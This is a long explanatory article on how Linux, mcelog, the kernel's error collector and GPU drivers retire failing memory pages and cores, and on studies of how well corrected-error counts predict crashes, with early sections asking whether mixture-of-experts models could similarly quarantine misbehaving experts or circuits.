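# Automatic isolation of failing hardware as a model for quarantining parts of an AI system

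## Corrected errors, experts and circuits: the background

Linux servers can count the memory errors that their hardware has corrected. When a single page of memory, usually 4 KB, collects too many of these errors, the operating system can stop using that page, and the machine keeps running with slightly less memory. On many servers, a background program called mcelog does the counting. A support page from the Linux vendor Red Hat, *Massive corrected memory error messages logged in /var/log/messages file*, gives an example. At 09:27:14 on 30 August, mcelog logged "Corrected memory errors on page 10f0fe000 exceed threshold 10 in 24h" and, within the same second, "Offlining page 10f0fe000". The hardware had corrected a wrong bit in that page ten times in a day, each time before any program received it, and mcelog took the page out of use after the tenth correction.

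A large AI model also consists of parts, many thousands of them in some designs. If one part misbehaved more and more often, the model's operator might prefer to switch it off and keep the rest running. Whether the server's method could work for an AI model depends on details of both systems, starting with how memory corrects errors.

### How memory repairs a flipped bit

A memory chip sometimes returns a 1 where the computer stored a 0, or the reverse. Error-correcting memory guards against this by storing check bits alongside the data. The mathematician Richard Hamming published a code of this kind in 1950 that is small enough to work through by hand.

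Take four data bits, 1011. The code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word and keeps positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits. Each check bit makes the number of ones even within its own group of positions:

- group 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The stored word is 0110011. If bit 6 flips, the memory returns 0110001. Group 1 still has an even number of ones, but groups 2 and 4 now have an odd number. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the bad bit. The hardware flips that bit back and passes on the right data.

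The code can't correct a word in which two bits have flipped. To detect such errors, designers add an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even. If bits 3 and 6 both flip, the total is still even, but groups 1 and 4 fail their checks. A single flip can't produce that combination, so the word must contain more than one error. The failed groups add up to 5, but bit 5 is correct, so the hardware can only report the error.

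With three flips, the code makes a wrong correction. If bits 3, 6 and 7 flip, the total is odd, as it would be after one flip, and only group 2 fails its check. The hardware then flips bit 2, which was correct, so the program receives 0000 instead of 1011 and the log records a corrected error.

Real memory uses the same principle on longer words. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reliability, Availability and Serviceability (RAS)* gives the example of a module with 64 data bits and 8 check bits in each word. The memory controller computes the check bits on every write and compares them on every read. Large machines need more protection than that. *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015) examines Cielo, a supercomputer of about 8,500 nodes at Los Alamos. It estimates that a code that repairs one flipped bit and detects two would have missed an error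 every 0.8 days if all the memory had come from the worst of Cielo's three suppliers. Cielo used a stronger code, which can repair any error confined to a single chip. Flips also tend to cluster. In DDR5, the current generation of server memory, most errors stay within a small region but span up to 16 bits per access, according to *Cerberus* (2026), a paper on the design of such codes. The one-flip example is therefore a simplification, though the division it produces holds for every code.

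A corrected error is one that the hardware detected and repaired, so the software received the right data. An uncorrected error is one that the hardware detected but could not repair. Its effect depends on where it occurs. An error in unused memory may do no harm. If the error is in an ordinary program's memory, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can kill that program and let it restart. If the error is in the kernel's own data, the Linux kernel documentation says the only reliable way to avoid further corruption is to halt or reboot the machine.

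### Errors and the faults behind them

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, using the standard definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state. A failure occurs when the service itself departs from what it should be. A fault can lie dormant for a long time. For example, a memory cell stuck at 1 causes no error as long as the bit stored there should be a 1.

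The stuck cell is also the main reason for retiring pages. Kleen's *mcelog*, the program's design paper from about 2010, describes a common case in which one bit sticks and its neighbours stay healthy. The hardware corrects the bit every time, so nothing breaks. But the simple code can correct only one bit per word, so if another bit in the same word flips for an unrelated reason, the error can no longer be corrected. Retiring the page removes that risk and gives up only 4 KB of memory.

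One fault can produce thousands or even millions of errors, so the error count is a poor measure of how many things are broken. Sridharan and colleagues compared Cielo with Hopper, a supercomputer in Oakland with the same kind of memory. Hopper logged memory errors at a little over four times Cielo's rate. But when the researchers grouped the errors by their underlying faults, Hopper had only 25 faults per billion hours of chip operation, while Cielo had 40. Part of the problem was that the processor's error register holds one corrected error at a time and discards later ones until the operating system reads it, which happens every few seconds, so the log is only a sample. The error count also depends on the software a machine runs, because a bad cell that no program reads produces few reports.

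In the log from 30 August, mcelog tried to take 38 different pages offline in about six seconds, and at least three of the attempts failed. Every location entry has the same processor socket and memory channel. There could be 38 separate defects, but one larger fault somewhere on that channel seems much more likely. If so, mcelog was removing the affected pages one at a time and leaving the fault itself in place.

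Linux can also stop using a processor core, one of the independent units that execute programs. Some Intel processors track the health of their caches, the small fast memories beside the cores, and report a "yellow" status when too many cache lines need repeated correction. mcelog then tries to take the cores that use that cache offline. Losing a core is a far bigger loss than losing a page, since each Hopper node had 24 cores but about 8.4 million pages in its 32 GB of memory.

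Both measures depend on knowing where an error came from. Finding the page is easy. In an example from Oracle's *Notification of Faults and Defects* (2015), the hardware reports a corrected error at address 45a3b50c0, and mcelog retires page 45a3b5000. The last three base-16 digits give the position within the page, so replacing them with zeros gives the page's address. Finding the physical module is harder, and some designs make it impossible. The Linux kernel documentation describes a "lock-step" mode in which the controller reads two modules together as one wide word. The extra check bits make correction much stronger, but the controller can no longer identify which module caused an error and has to attribute it to the pair.

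### The parts of a trained model

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two stages. First, attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Each head has its own learned rule for which tokens to copy from and what to copy. Then a feedforward network processes each token separately.

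A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward network with many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small learned function called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns the experts their subjects. The division of labour emerges in training and need not match one a person would draw.

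DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is no longer new, but its published design makes it a convenient example. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers. The first three have ordinary feedforward networks. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 for every token, and one shared expert that processes all tokens. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging models of this family, describes the shared expert's role as capturing general patterns. If u is the token's list of numbers as it enters this stage, the result is

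u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + g₂E₂(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the eight chosen ones, and each weight g is that expert's score divided by the sum of the eight scores. An expert that scored 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as one that scored 0.3. The choice of the eight also includes a small adjustment per expert that keeps the load even. An operator can bar an expert altogether by masking it, which means setting its score to minus infinity, and Li, Wang and colleagues used a mask of this kind in *ReviveMoE* (2026) for experts lost when a chip fails.

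An expert's size follows from the published totals. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The remaining 634 billion belong to the experts that the token skips, 248 in each of 58 layers, which makes about 44 million parameters per expert. The 14,848 routed experts together hold about 97 per cent of the model's parameters. As a fraction of the whole, one expert is larger than a memory page and smaller than a processor core.

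| Part of DeepSeek V3 | Number | Tokens that pass through it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 61 | all |
| Attention head | 7,808 (128 per layer) | all |
| Shared expert | 58 | all |
| Routed expert | 14,848 | about 1 in 32, if the load is even |

Engineers set the boundaries of all these parts before training began. Researchers can find other parts, such as features, only after training. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, that is, a pattern across that long list of numbers, that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. For example, one pattern might grow stronger when the text is in French. A model can hold many more features than the list has numbers, because the patterns overlap. The model's design does not specify how many features there are, and two search methods can find different sets.

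A circuit is a set of connected units that carry out an identifiable computation. One well-known circuit helps a model continue a repeated phrase. Suppose a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" appears again. An attention head in an early layer has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Captain". A head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark and raises the probability that the model predicts "Okafor" next. This computation requires both heads, but each may also take part in others, so the boundaries of a circuit are much less clear than those of an expert.

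Researchers learn what such a part does mainly by ablation, which means removing its contribution, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value, and observing what changes. A technician runs the same kind of test by pulling out a suspect memory module to see whether the errors stop. Quarantine would use the same intervention to keep the part out for as long as it seems unsafe.

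### From detection to isolation

The server's procedure for a failing page comes to six steps:

1. Detect. The check bits reveal that a word has changed since the computer wrote it.
2. Attribute. The address of the word identifies its page.
3. Count. mcelog adds the error to that page's counter, which drains over time, so that it measures a rate and old errors stop mattering.
4. Compare. mcelog checks the counter against a limit, by default ten errors in 24 hours.
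5. Isolate. The kernel copies the contents of the page elsewhere and withdraws the page from use.
6. Carry on. Programs keep running, and the machine has 4 KB less.

It is unclear whether each step has a working equivalent in a learned system. Counting and comparing are simple, although the limit needs some basis. Even for memory, the Linux kernel documentation describes corrected errors only as a possible predictor of uncorrected ones. The other four steps depend on properties of memory that a model may not share.

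Memory errors have an exact definition, because the correct value is whatever the computer last wrote. Most of what a language model produces has no stored original to compare with, so some other method would have to flag anomalous events early, while they were still as harmless as a corrected memory error.

An error in an AI model would have no address to show which component caused it. A single token in DeepSeek V3 passes through 464 routed experts, every shared expert and all 7,808 attention heads, and each layer adds together the contributions of its components. The problem resembles that of the lock-step memory modules, except that the error could come from any of more than 8,000 components instead of two.

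The kernel can move data out of a memory page before it takes the page out of use. An operator can't empty an expert in the same way, because its 44 million parameters are themselves the contents. If the operator masks the expert, the router sends its tokens to the next-best candidates, which learned something else in training. Experiments are needed to determine how much the model can still do, and whether the unwanted behaviour disappears with the expert or recurs in its replacements.

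## How Linux takes failing memory pages and cores out of use

When the memory controller repairs a wrong bit, the processor records the error in its machine-check registers, which store reports of hardware errors. The record shows whether the hardware corrected the error and, on most servers, the physical address where it happened.

The Linux kernel then reads the registers. Older systems do this on a timer, while newer Intel processors send an interrupt when there is something to read. The kernel handles uncorrected errors itself, because it may have to kill a program immediately. It passes corrected errors to mcelog through a special file, /dev/mcelog.

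mcelog once ran as a scheduled job every five minutes. The project's overview page, *Linux x86 machine check user space processing utility*, lists two drawbacks of that arrangement. Reports could arrive up to ten minutes late, and each run started from nothing, so mcelog couldn't build up a count for each page. The project now recommends running it as a daemon, a program that stays active in the background. Kleen warned that at least one popular version of Linux installed the daemon without enabling it, which left those machines with no log of memory errors at all.

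### Counting the errors on one page

The counting code, which Kleen (2009) wrote, first discards records without an address and records of uncorrected errors. On one family of Intel server processors, Sandy Bridge-EP, it also discards duplicates, because the hardware and the firmware can each report the same error. It then rounds the address down to the start of the page and looks for that page in a table. If the page isn't there, mcelog adds an entry for it. Only pages with reported errors get an entry, so the table usually stays small.

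Each entry holds a lifetime total and a leaky bucket, and only the bucket can trigger action. Kleen's reason is that even a machine with healthy memory will exceed any fixed total if it runs long enough. The rule below follows Kleen's (2009) source code, with simpler names. The limit is 10, the period is 24 hours, and "start" is initially the time of the page's first error.

```
when a corrected error arrives for a page:
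    elapsed = time of this error - start
    if elapsed >= period:
        drain = round_down(elapsed / period * limit)
        count = max(0, count - drain)
        start = time of this error
    count = count + 1
    if count >= limit:
        count = 0
        run the trigger
```

Suppose that one page has ten errors in six minutes, and another has nine errors a day at equal intervals.

| Error | Ten in six minutes | Count | Nine a day | Count |
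|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 min | 1 | 0 h | 1 |
| 2 | 40 s | 2 | 2 h 40 min | 2 |
| 9 | 5 min 20 s | 9 | 21 h 20 min | 9 |
| 10 | 6 min | 10, so the trigger runs | 24 h | emptied, then 1 |

The page with the burst reaches the limit on its tenth error, and mcelog acts. On the other page, the tenth error arrives exactly 24 hours after the first, so the code empties the bucket before counting that error. This repeats every day, so mcelog takes no action even after 270 errors in 30 days.

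That outcome depends on the errors being perfectly evenly spaced. If the tenth error came one second early, the bucket would still hold nine and the trigger would run. Real errors are rarely so regular. If they arrive at random, averaging nine a day, the chance of filling the bucket within 24 hours of the first error is about 54 per cent. mcelog would then almost certainly retire the page within the month, and probably within a few days.

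The bucket also empties all at once instead of leaking gradually, because the code drains at least 10 errors whenever it drains any, and the count is never above 9 at that point. mcelog can therefore miss some bursts. If a page had one error yesterday, eight more just before the 24-hour mark and nine just after it, mcelog would not act, even though 17 errors had arrived within minutes.

Kleen described ten errors in 24 hours as a conservative limit for the DDR3 memory of around 2010. The mcelog project's change history includes a 2022 change by Tony Luck, an Intel engineer, to lower the default limit for retiring pages. He reverted it in 2024 and then made it again. A configuration file packaged by AlmaLinux (2022) may explain why. A new comment in the file recommends retiring pages more aggressively, but the line below it, which went from ten errors to two, sets the limit for a whole memory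 module. By default, mcelog only logs a warning when a module exceeds that limit, so the edit made warnings come sooner but did not change when pages were retired.

### Soft offlining, step by step

When a page's bucket fills, mcelog logs a message and runs a script, to which the administrator can add actions such as sending an alert. It then writes the page's address to a kernel file called soft_offline_page. The kernel does the rest in three steps:

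1. Copy. The kernel finds a free page elsewhere in memory and copies the contents there. If nothing needs the contents, it can drop them instead.
2. Remap. Programs don't use physical addresses. They use virtual ones, which the processor translates with the help of tables that the kernel maintains. The kernel changes the relevant entry, so the same virtual address now leads to the new page.
3. Withdraw. The kernel removes the old page from its stock of usable memory and doesn't hand it out again.

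Soft offlining works because the hardware can still correct the page's errors while the kernel copies it, so the copy is correct and the program that owns the data keeps running. After an uncorrected error, the kernel has to use hard offlining, which withdraws the page without saving the damaged data and may kill the program.

mcelog's settings include soft offlining, hard offlining, and a combination that tries the hard method if the soft one fails. There is also a setting called "account", which counts errors without retiring anything. CentOS, a free version of Red Hat's system, shipped mcelog with the soft setting.

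Linux was not the first system to retire pages. Sun's Solaris already did so, and Kleen cites a 2006 assessment of the practice.

#### Pages that can't move

The kernel can soft-offline free pages and pages that hold program memory or file data, which together make up most of the memory on common workloads. It generally can't move its own data structures, because other parts of the kernel refer to them directly and there is no single table entry to change.

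In one example from the Red Hat log, mcelog tried to retire page 83e8bd000, but the attempt failed and the kernel logged "unknown non LRU page type". The kernel tracks ordinary program and file pages on its LRU ("least recently used") lists. This page was not on them, and the kernel had no method for moving it.

In Kleen's original code, mcelog marked such a page as "offline-failed" and did not try again, so the page stayed in use. Since early 2025, mcelog has retried by default, waiting longer after each failure. A retry can succeed if the page's use has changed. Soft offlining still cannot remove memory that the kernel holds permanently, where an uncorrected error would do the most damage because it can bring down the whole machine.

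#### Huge pages

Some programs use huge pages, typically 2 MB each, because one table entry can then cover as much memory as 512 ordinary pages. The first version of soft offlining didn't support huge pages. According to Sysctl Explorer's *enable_soft_offline*, a copy of the kernel's documentation, the current kernel does, with drawbacks that depend on the kind of huge page.

The kernel assembles transparent huge pages without any request from the program. If one of them contains a bad 4 KB page, the kernel splits the huge page into ordinary pages and moves only the bad page's data elsewhere. The program keeps its data but has one fewer huge page, which slows its memory access.

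HugeTLB pages come from a pool that the administrator reserves in advance. To take a failing one out of use, the kernel copies the entire huge page to a free one from the pool, then breaks the original up into ordinary pages. It doesn't replace the original, so the pool shrinks by one page. A single weak bit can therefore remove 2 MB from the pool of a database that depends on a fixed number of huge pages.

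#### What happens at reboot

The kernel keeps its list of retired pages only in memory, so a restart erases it. The page with the stuck bit then returns to service until it again produces enough errors to fill its bucket.

Linux doesn't keep its list of failing pages across reboots, and Kleen gives simplicity as the reason. A technician may replace a memory module while the machine is off, and a saved list would then keep healthy pages in the new module out of use. To avoid this, Linux would have to detect which modules had changed. Discarding the list is simpler, but it returns every page to use, including those that are still failing.

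### Cores with a failing cache

Caches have check bits too, but mcelog lets the processor count their errors. Some Intel processors count the cache lines (the small blocks in which a cache stores data) that need repeated correction. They report the cache's status as "green" up to a limit that their designers chose, and "yellow" above it. Counting these lines measures damage better than counting errors, since a stuck bit affects only one line, however many errors it causes.

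According to Intel's manual, which Kleen quotes, a yellow cache still works correctly, but the owner should have the system serviced within a few weeks. Before then, mcelog runs a script with a list of all the cores that share the cache, and the script tells the kernel to take them offline. The kernel stops scheduling programs on those cores, so nothing uses the weak cache, and the machine continues with less computing power.

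The number of cores lost depends on which cache is failing. The caches closest to a core usually serve that core alone, while the largest cache often serves every core on the chip. A yellow report could therefore lead to the loss of one core or most of a processor. Debian's *mcelog.triggers* manual page says the script leaves the last running core online. Early versions of Linux also couldn't take the first core offline.

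Automatic isolation can go wrong. Judging by their titles, several of mcelog's 2026 fixes concern this script. One stops mcelog from trying to take an "unknown" core offline. Another, merged in October, stops the script from taking cores offline when its DO_OFFLINE option is 0, which should prevent this. The method also relies on the cache's check bits, so it can't detect a core that calculates wrong answers without reporting an error.

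### The kernel's own counter

The kernel also has a built-in counter, the Correctable Errors Collector, which works without a daemon. Borislav Petkov of the Linux company SUSE wrote it, and the comments in Petkov's *RAS Correctable Errors Collector* (2017) call it "a simple gadget". Its table fits into a single 4 KB page and has room for 512 entries of 64 bits each. An entry packs together three numbers:

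- the number of the memory page
- an error count of 10 bits, which can go up to 1,023
- an age marker of 2 bits, from 3 (recent) down to 0 (old)

Each new error raises the page's count by one and resets its marker to 3. The collector lowers all the markers by one every 24 hours and after every 128 errors. When the table is full and another error arrives, the collector discards the entry with the lowest marker. If several entries tie for the lowest marker, it discards the one with the lowest count. When a page's count reaches the limit, the collector sends the kernel a request to soft-offline the page and deletes the entry.

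Ageing only determines which entries the collector discards. Unlike a leaky bucket, it never lowers an error count. If the limit is two, Linux will retire a page after two errors even if they are a year apart, as long as the machine hasn't restarted and the table hasn't filled up.

The limit was originally 1,023, the largest number that fits into 10 bits. In June 2022, Luck, in *RAS/CEC*, proposed lowering it to two, and Petkov objected. Luck argued that retiring a page takes only 4 KB from a machine that may have hundreds of gigabytes, while an uncorrected error kills a program or crashes the machine. A stray particle could cause a single error. But Luck's own desktop computer had 16 million pages, so a second random hit on the same page would be very unlikely, and a memory defect is a more likely explanation for a second error.

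Petkov replied that a module can produce corrected errors harmlessly for years, and that modern error-correcting codes can correct for the failure of an entire memory chip. On that view, a limit of two would take memory out of use that still works well enough. Luck answered that a cloud company with 100,000 servers, 8 modules per server and 18 chips per module has 14.4 million chips. At 248 faults per billion hours of chip operation, it should expect nearly 600 faults a week. Petkov responded that such a company could set a lower limit for itself, and that this was no reason to impose one on everybody.

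They agreed to change the limit only for Intel systems. The version Luck submitted in August sets it to two there and leaves it at 1,023 elsewhere, because AMD advised that its systems didn't need the change. Luck's argument about the amount of memory lost seems sound for ordinary pages, but it is weaker for HugeTLB pages, where the loss is much more than 4 KB.

The e-mails describe the new limit as two errors in 24 hours, but the code is stricter because the count never falls. One Oracle server logged 86 corrected errors between 9 November 2024 and 24 February 2025, all in the same part of one memory module. The average was less than one a day, so errors would probably never have reached a limit of ten a day. But two pages appear twice among the five addresses that Oracle lists, and with a limit of two, the collector would have retired both.

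### Who sets the policy

On some servers, a third counter runs in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. It counts corrected errors before Linux receives any report of them. When the count reaches the firmware's own limit, the firmware sends Linux an error record with a "threshold exceeded" flag, and a kernel driver called GHES triggers soft-offlining of the page. Oracle notes that the limit in mcelog's settings has no effect on this process. The kernel may therefore retire pages for reasons unrelated to how an administrator has configured mcelog.

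In June 2024, Google engineer Jiaqi Yan's *Userspace controls soft-offline pages* proposed a switch that would let administrators turn off soft offlining. Yan called the idea that many corrected errors develop into an uncorrected one a "not-fully-proved theory". But soft offlining has definite drawbacks, especially for huge pages.

Kleen called the proposal "amusing (or maybe sad)". In the original design, a program in user space, outside the kernel, decided when to retire a page, and the kernel only carried out its requests. Later developers moved that decision into the kernel, where Kleen thought it worked badly, and now Yan was trying to move it back out. Kleen advised using mcelog or a similar daemon.

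Yan agreed that the policy belonged in user space but argued that a daemon was not enough, because on ARM processors mcelog's interface doesn't work and no daemon can stop the GHES driver from retiring pages. Kleen conceded the point about ARM and added that the interface doesn't work on AMD processors either. Kleen would still have preferred to disable the kernel's counters before they did the work of tracking errors, but called the switch "a step in the right direction".

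Linux 6.11 introduced the switch under the name enable_soft_offline. The default value, 1, leaves soft offlining on. At 0, the kernel refuses all requests to soft-offline a page, including those from the Correctable Errors Collector and from the GHES driver on ARM. The switch is broader than Yan's purpose requires, because it also blocks requests from any daemon that relies on soft offlining. Oracle advises against turning soft offlining off on critical servers unless someone is monitoring the corrected errors closely, but suggests that an administrator might do so until a time-sensitive task has finished.

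The switch also treats all pages alike. openEuler's *Add Support for Disabling Hugetlb in soft_offline_page*, a patch for a Chinese version of Linux, explains that the firmware has no information about how Linux is using a page, so its report may lead the kernel to break up a HugeTLB page that a program depends on. Before the patch, the only protection was to turn off soft offlining altogether. In September 2025, Meyer's *mm/memory-failure* proposed a finer setting for the main kernel. A value of 1 would exclude HugeTLB pages from soft offlining, and a new value of 2 would include them.

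### mcelog and rasdaemon today

mcelog is still under development. Version 213 came out in October 2026, and releases over the preceding year added support for new Intel processors such as Nova Lake. Red Hat still supplied an update to it for version 9.6 of its server system, as *RHBA 2025:7044* (2025) records. But the program's reach is limited. In August 2026, a contributor to Fedora Discussion's *Should Fedora continue installing mcelog by default?* reported that mcelog consistently failed to start on modern AMD processors. Updating from Fedora's version 175 to version 212 made no difference.

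The alternative is rasdaemon, which worked on the same machines. It gets its reports through the kernel's newer event system and can store them in a database, which makes them easier to search than mcelog's text log. It can also retire pages. In 2022, when its default limit was 50 errors in 24 hours, Luck proposed in *rasdaemon* lowering it to two. Some participants in the Fedora discussion favoured rasdaemon as the replacement. Another suggested that mcelog could exit without an error on hardware it doesn't support.

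For a new server with AMD or ARM processors, rasdaemon is the obvious choice over mcelog. But mcelog is still a good example of the method because its code is short and covers every step from the error record to the retired page.

### Retiring memory on GPUs

Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and their own method for handling weak cells. NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement* (2019) describes this method for the company's older data-centre GPUs. The driver retires a 64 KB page after one uncorrected error or two corrected errors at the same address, but not after two corrected errors at different addresses in the page.

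The driver writes the page's address to a small permanent memory on the card without moving any data, and the page stays in use until every program has stopped and the driver has restarted the GPU. After that, the driver excludes the page from use. The list of excluded pages survives reboots, and nobody can return a page to service. Keeping such a list is harder in Linux because the computer's memory modules can change between boots, whereas a GPU's memory chips are fixed to the same card that stores the list.

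A card can retire at most 64 pages, or 4 MB in total. NVIDIA treats the number of retired pages as a sign of the card's overall health. A card with 60 retired pages qualifies for return to the manufacturer, and NVIDIA will consider one with only 15 if it keeps retiring at least one more each week. mcelog has no comparable rule for pages, so in the case recorded in the Red Hat log, it could keep retiring them one by one even though a larger fault was probably to blame.

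Since the Ampere generation of 2020, NVIDIA's GPUs have repaired memory instead of taking part of it out of use. Each memory bank has spare rows, and the hardware can permanently redirect a weak row's address to one of them. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a maximum of 512 replacements per GPU. A replacement doesn't reduce memory capacity or leave a gap in the address space, but it takes effect only after the GPU is reset.

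If a bank has no spare rows left and a row develops an uncorrectable error, the GPU can reassign a spare that it had used to replace a row with correctable errors. The older scheme could not do this because every retirement was permanent.

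## How well corrected errors predict memory failure

Linux's practice of retiring a page after a set number of corrected errors makes sense only if those errors tend to precede more serious ones. Some researchers have tested this by counting all the later errors that a retirement rule would have prevented. Even very simple rules do well by that measure, but the hardware would have corrected nearly all of those errors anyway. Other researchers counted only uncorrected errors, which can crash the machine, and found that the same rules missed most of them.

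### Errors that repeat

Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder, in *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice* (2012), studied memory errors on two IBM Blue Gene supercomputers, a Canadian research cluster and 20,000 machines at Google. A machine that had logged one error had a more than 80 per cent chance of logging another, and after a handful of errors the chance was above 95 per cent. They attributed most repeats to damaged hardware, since stray particles would almost never strike the same address twice. On the Blue Gene machines, the worst tenth of the memory pages with errors produced more than 90 per cent of all errors.

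The researchers then replayed the Blue Gene logs in a simulation, retiring pages under several rules and counting the errors each rule would have prevented. Some rules use the layout of a memory chip, which stores bits in grids of rows and columns. The page counts in the table are averages across machines that had errors.

| When to retire | Blue Gene/L: pages | Blue Gene/L: errors avoided | Blue Gene/P: pages | Blue Gene/P: errors avoided |
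|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page, after a repeat at one address | 2.2 | 94.2% | 4.8 | 86.3% |
| A page, after its first error | 3.8 | 96.8% | 17.6 | 91.4% |
| A whole row, after two errors in it | 33.9 | 95.6% | 158 | 92.6% |
| A whole column, after two errors in it | 14,336 | 96.5% | 49,989 | 91.9% |

Retiring a page only after an error repeated at the same address removed the fewest pages and still avoided most of the errors. Retiring columns was impractical. On Blue Gene/P it would have removed about 195 MB from the average affected machine, a tenth of its memory, and avoided hardly any more errors than the first-error rule.

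Blue Gene/P also logged more serious errors that only chipkill, a code that can compensate for a whole failed chip, could correct. These errors could have crashed a machine without chipkill. Of the machines that had an error of any kind, 7 per cent later had a chipkill error, rising to about 20 per cent if errors had recurred along one row or column. Retiring pages at the first error would have avoided 71 per cent of the chipkill errors.

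This is better evidence than a count of routine errors, but it probably still overstates how well the rule works. One fault can produce thousands of chipkill errors, and the simulation credited the rule with avoiding every error that came after the page was retired. On a machine with a weaker error-correcting code, the first error from that fault could already have caused a crash.

### Facebook's deployment

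Meza, Wu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Memory Errors in Large-Scale Production Data Centers* (2015), tried page retirement on 12,276 of Facebook's working servers. They used the most aggressive rule, retiring any page at its first error. Linux forgets its retired pages at reboot, so they kept a list for each server in a central database, which the kernel read at startup. Somebody then had to update the database whenever a technician replaced a memory module, the complication Kleen had wanted to avoid. If a server lost more than 5 per cent of its memory, the system opened a repair ticket.

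Logged errors fell by about 67 per cent between day 18, just before the first tests, and day 50, when the rule had been running on all the servers for 25 days. The decline was gradual, probably because some damaged pages produced the error that triggered their retirement only when a program read them. About 6 per cent of attempts to retire a page failed at first, in one case because the kernel was loading data into the page and could not lock it.

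Meza and colleagues compare their 67 per cent with the 86 to 94 per cent that Hwang and colleagues simulated for the rule that waits for a repeat error at the same address. Facebook used the first-error rule, for which the simulation gave 91 to 97 per cent, so the real servers fell even further short than the comparison suggests. Retiring a page always succeeds in the simulation, which explains some of the gap. Meza and colleagues suspect that the simulation also included errors from faulty processor sockets and memory channels. Across Facebook's whole fleet, faults in memory controllers and channels caused most of the errors, and retiring pages doesn't repair a channel.

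The 67 per cent figure is uncertain. All the servers received the new rule within a few days, so there was no comparison group, and a few bad machines can dominate the total. At the start of the study, one server with a failed memory bank produced so many errors that the researchers excluded the first week from their comparison. Facebook also flagged any server with more than 100 corrected errors in a week for repair, which may have contributed to the decline if the policy continued during the trial.

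The bigger limitation is that Facebook counted errors, not crashes. A retired page can't log errors, so retiring damaged pages reduces the count even if none of them would ever have caused a crash. Crashes were probably too rare to measure. In an average month, 0.03 per cent of Facebook's servers had an uncorrected error. At that rate, about four of the 12,276 servers would have one.

Facebook's repair policy provides some indirect evidence on crashes. Corrected errors were 69 times as common as uncorrected ones at Facebook, but only 25 times as common in an earlier study at Google, where technicians replaced memory only after an uncorrected error. Meza and colleagues suggest that earlier repair could therefore cut uncorrected errors by a factor of up to 2.8. I would not rely much on that number, because the two companies had different hardware and collected their data years apart. It also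 applies to replacing modules, not retiring pages.

### Counting crashes instead of errors

In *Fault-Aware Prediction-Guided Page Offlining for Uncorrectable Memory Error Prevention*, Du, Li and colleagues at Intel and the Chinese internet company ByteDance tested page retirement as a way to prevent uncorrected errors. They used six months of logs, ending in February 2021, from about 10,000 ByteDance servers with DDR4 memory. The logs contained about 900,000 corrected errors from around 1,200 servers, and 195 uncorrected errors, each on a different server. ByteDance had page retirement switched off throughout, so the logs show what happens without it.

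The researchers applied each retirement rule to the corrected errors in their original order. They counted an uncorrected error as avoided if it occurred in a page already retired under that rule.

| Rule | Memory lost (KB) | Uncorrected errors avoided, of 195 | KB lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page, at its first error | 724,184 | 51 | 14,200 |
| Page, at its second error | 135,244 | 40 | 3,381 |
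| Page, at 10 errors in 24 hours (Linux) | 12,740 | 11 | 1,158 |
| Page, at 16 errors in 24 hours (Windows) | 7,528 | 5 | 1,506 |
| Fault-aware rule, loosest setting | 17,856 | 65 | 275 |
| Fault-aware rule, stricter setting | 8,640 | 54 | 160 |

The Linux rule avoided 11 of the 195 uncorrected errors, so its recall, the share of real failures that raised an alarm in time, was 5.64 per cent. The rule took 12,740 KB of memory out of use, or 3,185 pages, and only 11 of those pages later had an uncorrected error. Its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was therefore 0.35 per cent, or about one page in 290.

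A lower limit prevents more failures. Retiring every page at its first error avoided 51 uncorrected errors. This retired 57 times as much memory as the Linux rule, but still only about 600 KB for each server with errors. The more serious problem is that it failed to avoid the other 144 uncorrected errors. Since the first-error rule retires every page that logs an error, these must have struck pages that had logged none since the records began, and no rule that considers each page separately could have avoided them.

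### Why counting by row works better

Servers spread neighbouring addresses across several memory modules to read from them in parallel. As a result, one row in a module holds pieces of many pages, up to about 48 on ByteDance's type of server. If the circuit that drives the row is damaged, all those pages are at risk, but mcelog counts each page's errors separately.

In one memory row at ByteDance, a page had ten corrected errors in six minutes, enough for Linux to retire it. Another page in the row had one corrected error. The uncorrected error occurred in a third page, which had no corrected errors. Counting corrected errors across the whole row would therefore have given a warning that was missing from the third page's own record.

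But a high count for a row isn't enough to predict failure either. Another row had 908 corrected errors at 52 places across 19 pages. Four of those pages reached the Linux limit, yet the row never had an uncorrected error. A row on a different server had only 128 corrected errors, and none of its pages reached the limit, but one of those pages had an uncorrected error.

The fault-aware rule that Du and colleagues propose can tell these two rows apart. It works in three steps:

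1. Find a faulty row. The rule looks at a row's corrected errors over the past 24 hours. If they occurred at enough different places, far enough apart, it treats the row as faulty.
2. Check which bits were wrong. The rule counts the corrected errors whose pattern of wrong bits the error-correcting code can't always repair.
3. Retire the pages. If a faulty row has enough of these risky errors, the rule retires every page with data in that row.

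A memory chip sends its data over several wires in a series of beats, so an error can affect one or more wires in one or more beats. With one published error-correcting code, the hardware can always repair errors confined to half of the wires, but only some of the errors that involve all the wires during the first half of the beats. A corrected error of the second kind is a near miss, because a slightly different set of wrong bits could have been uncorrectable.

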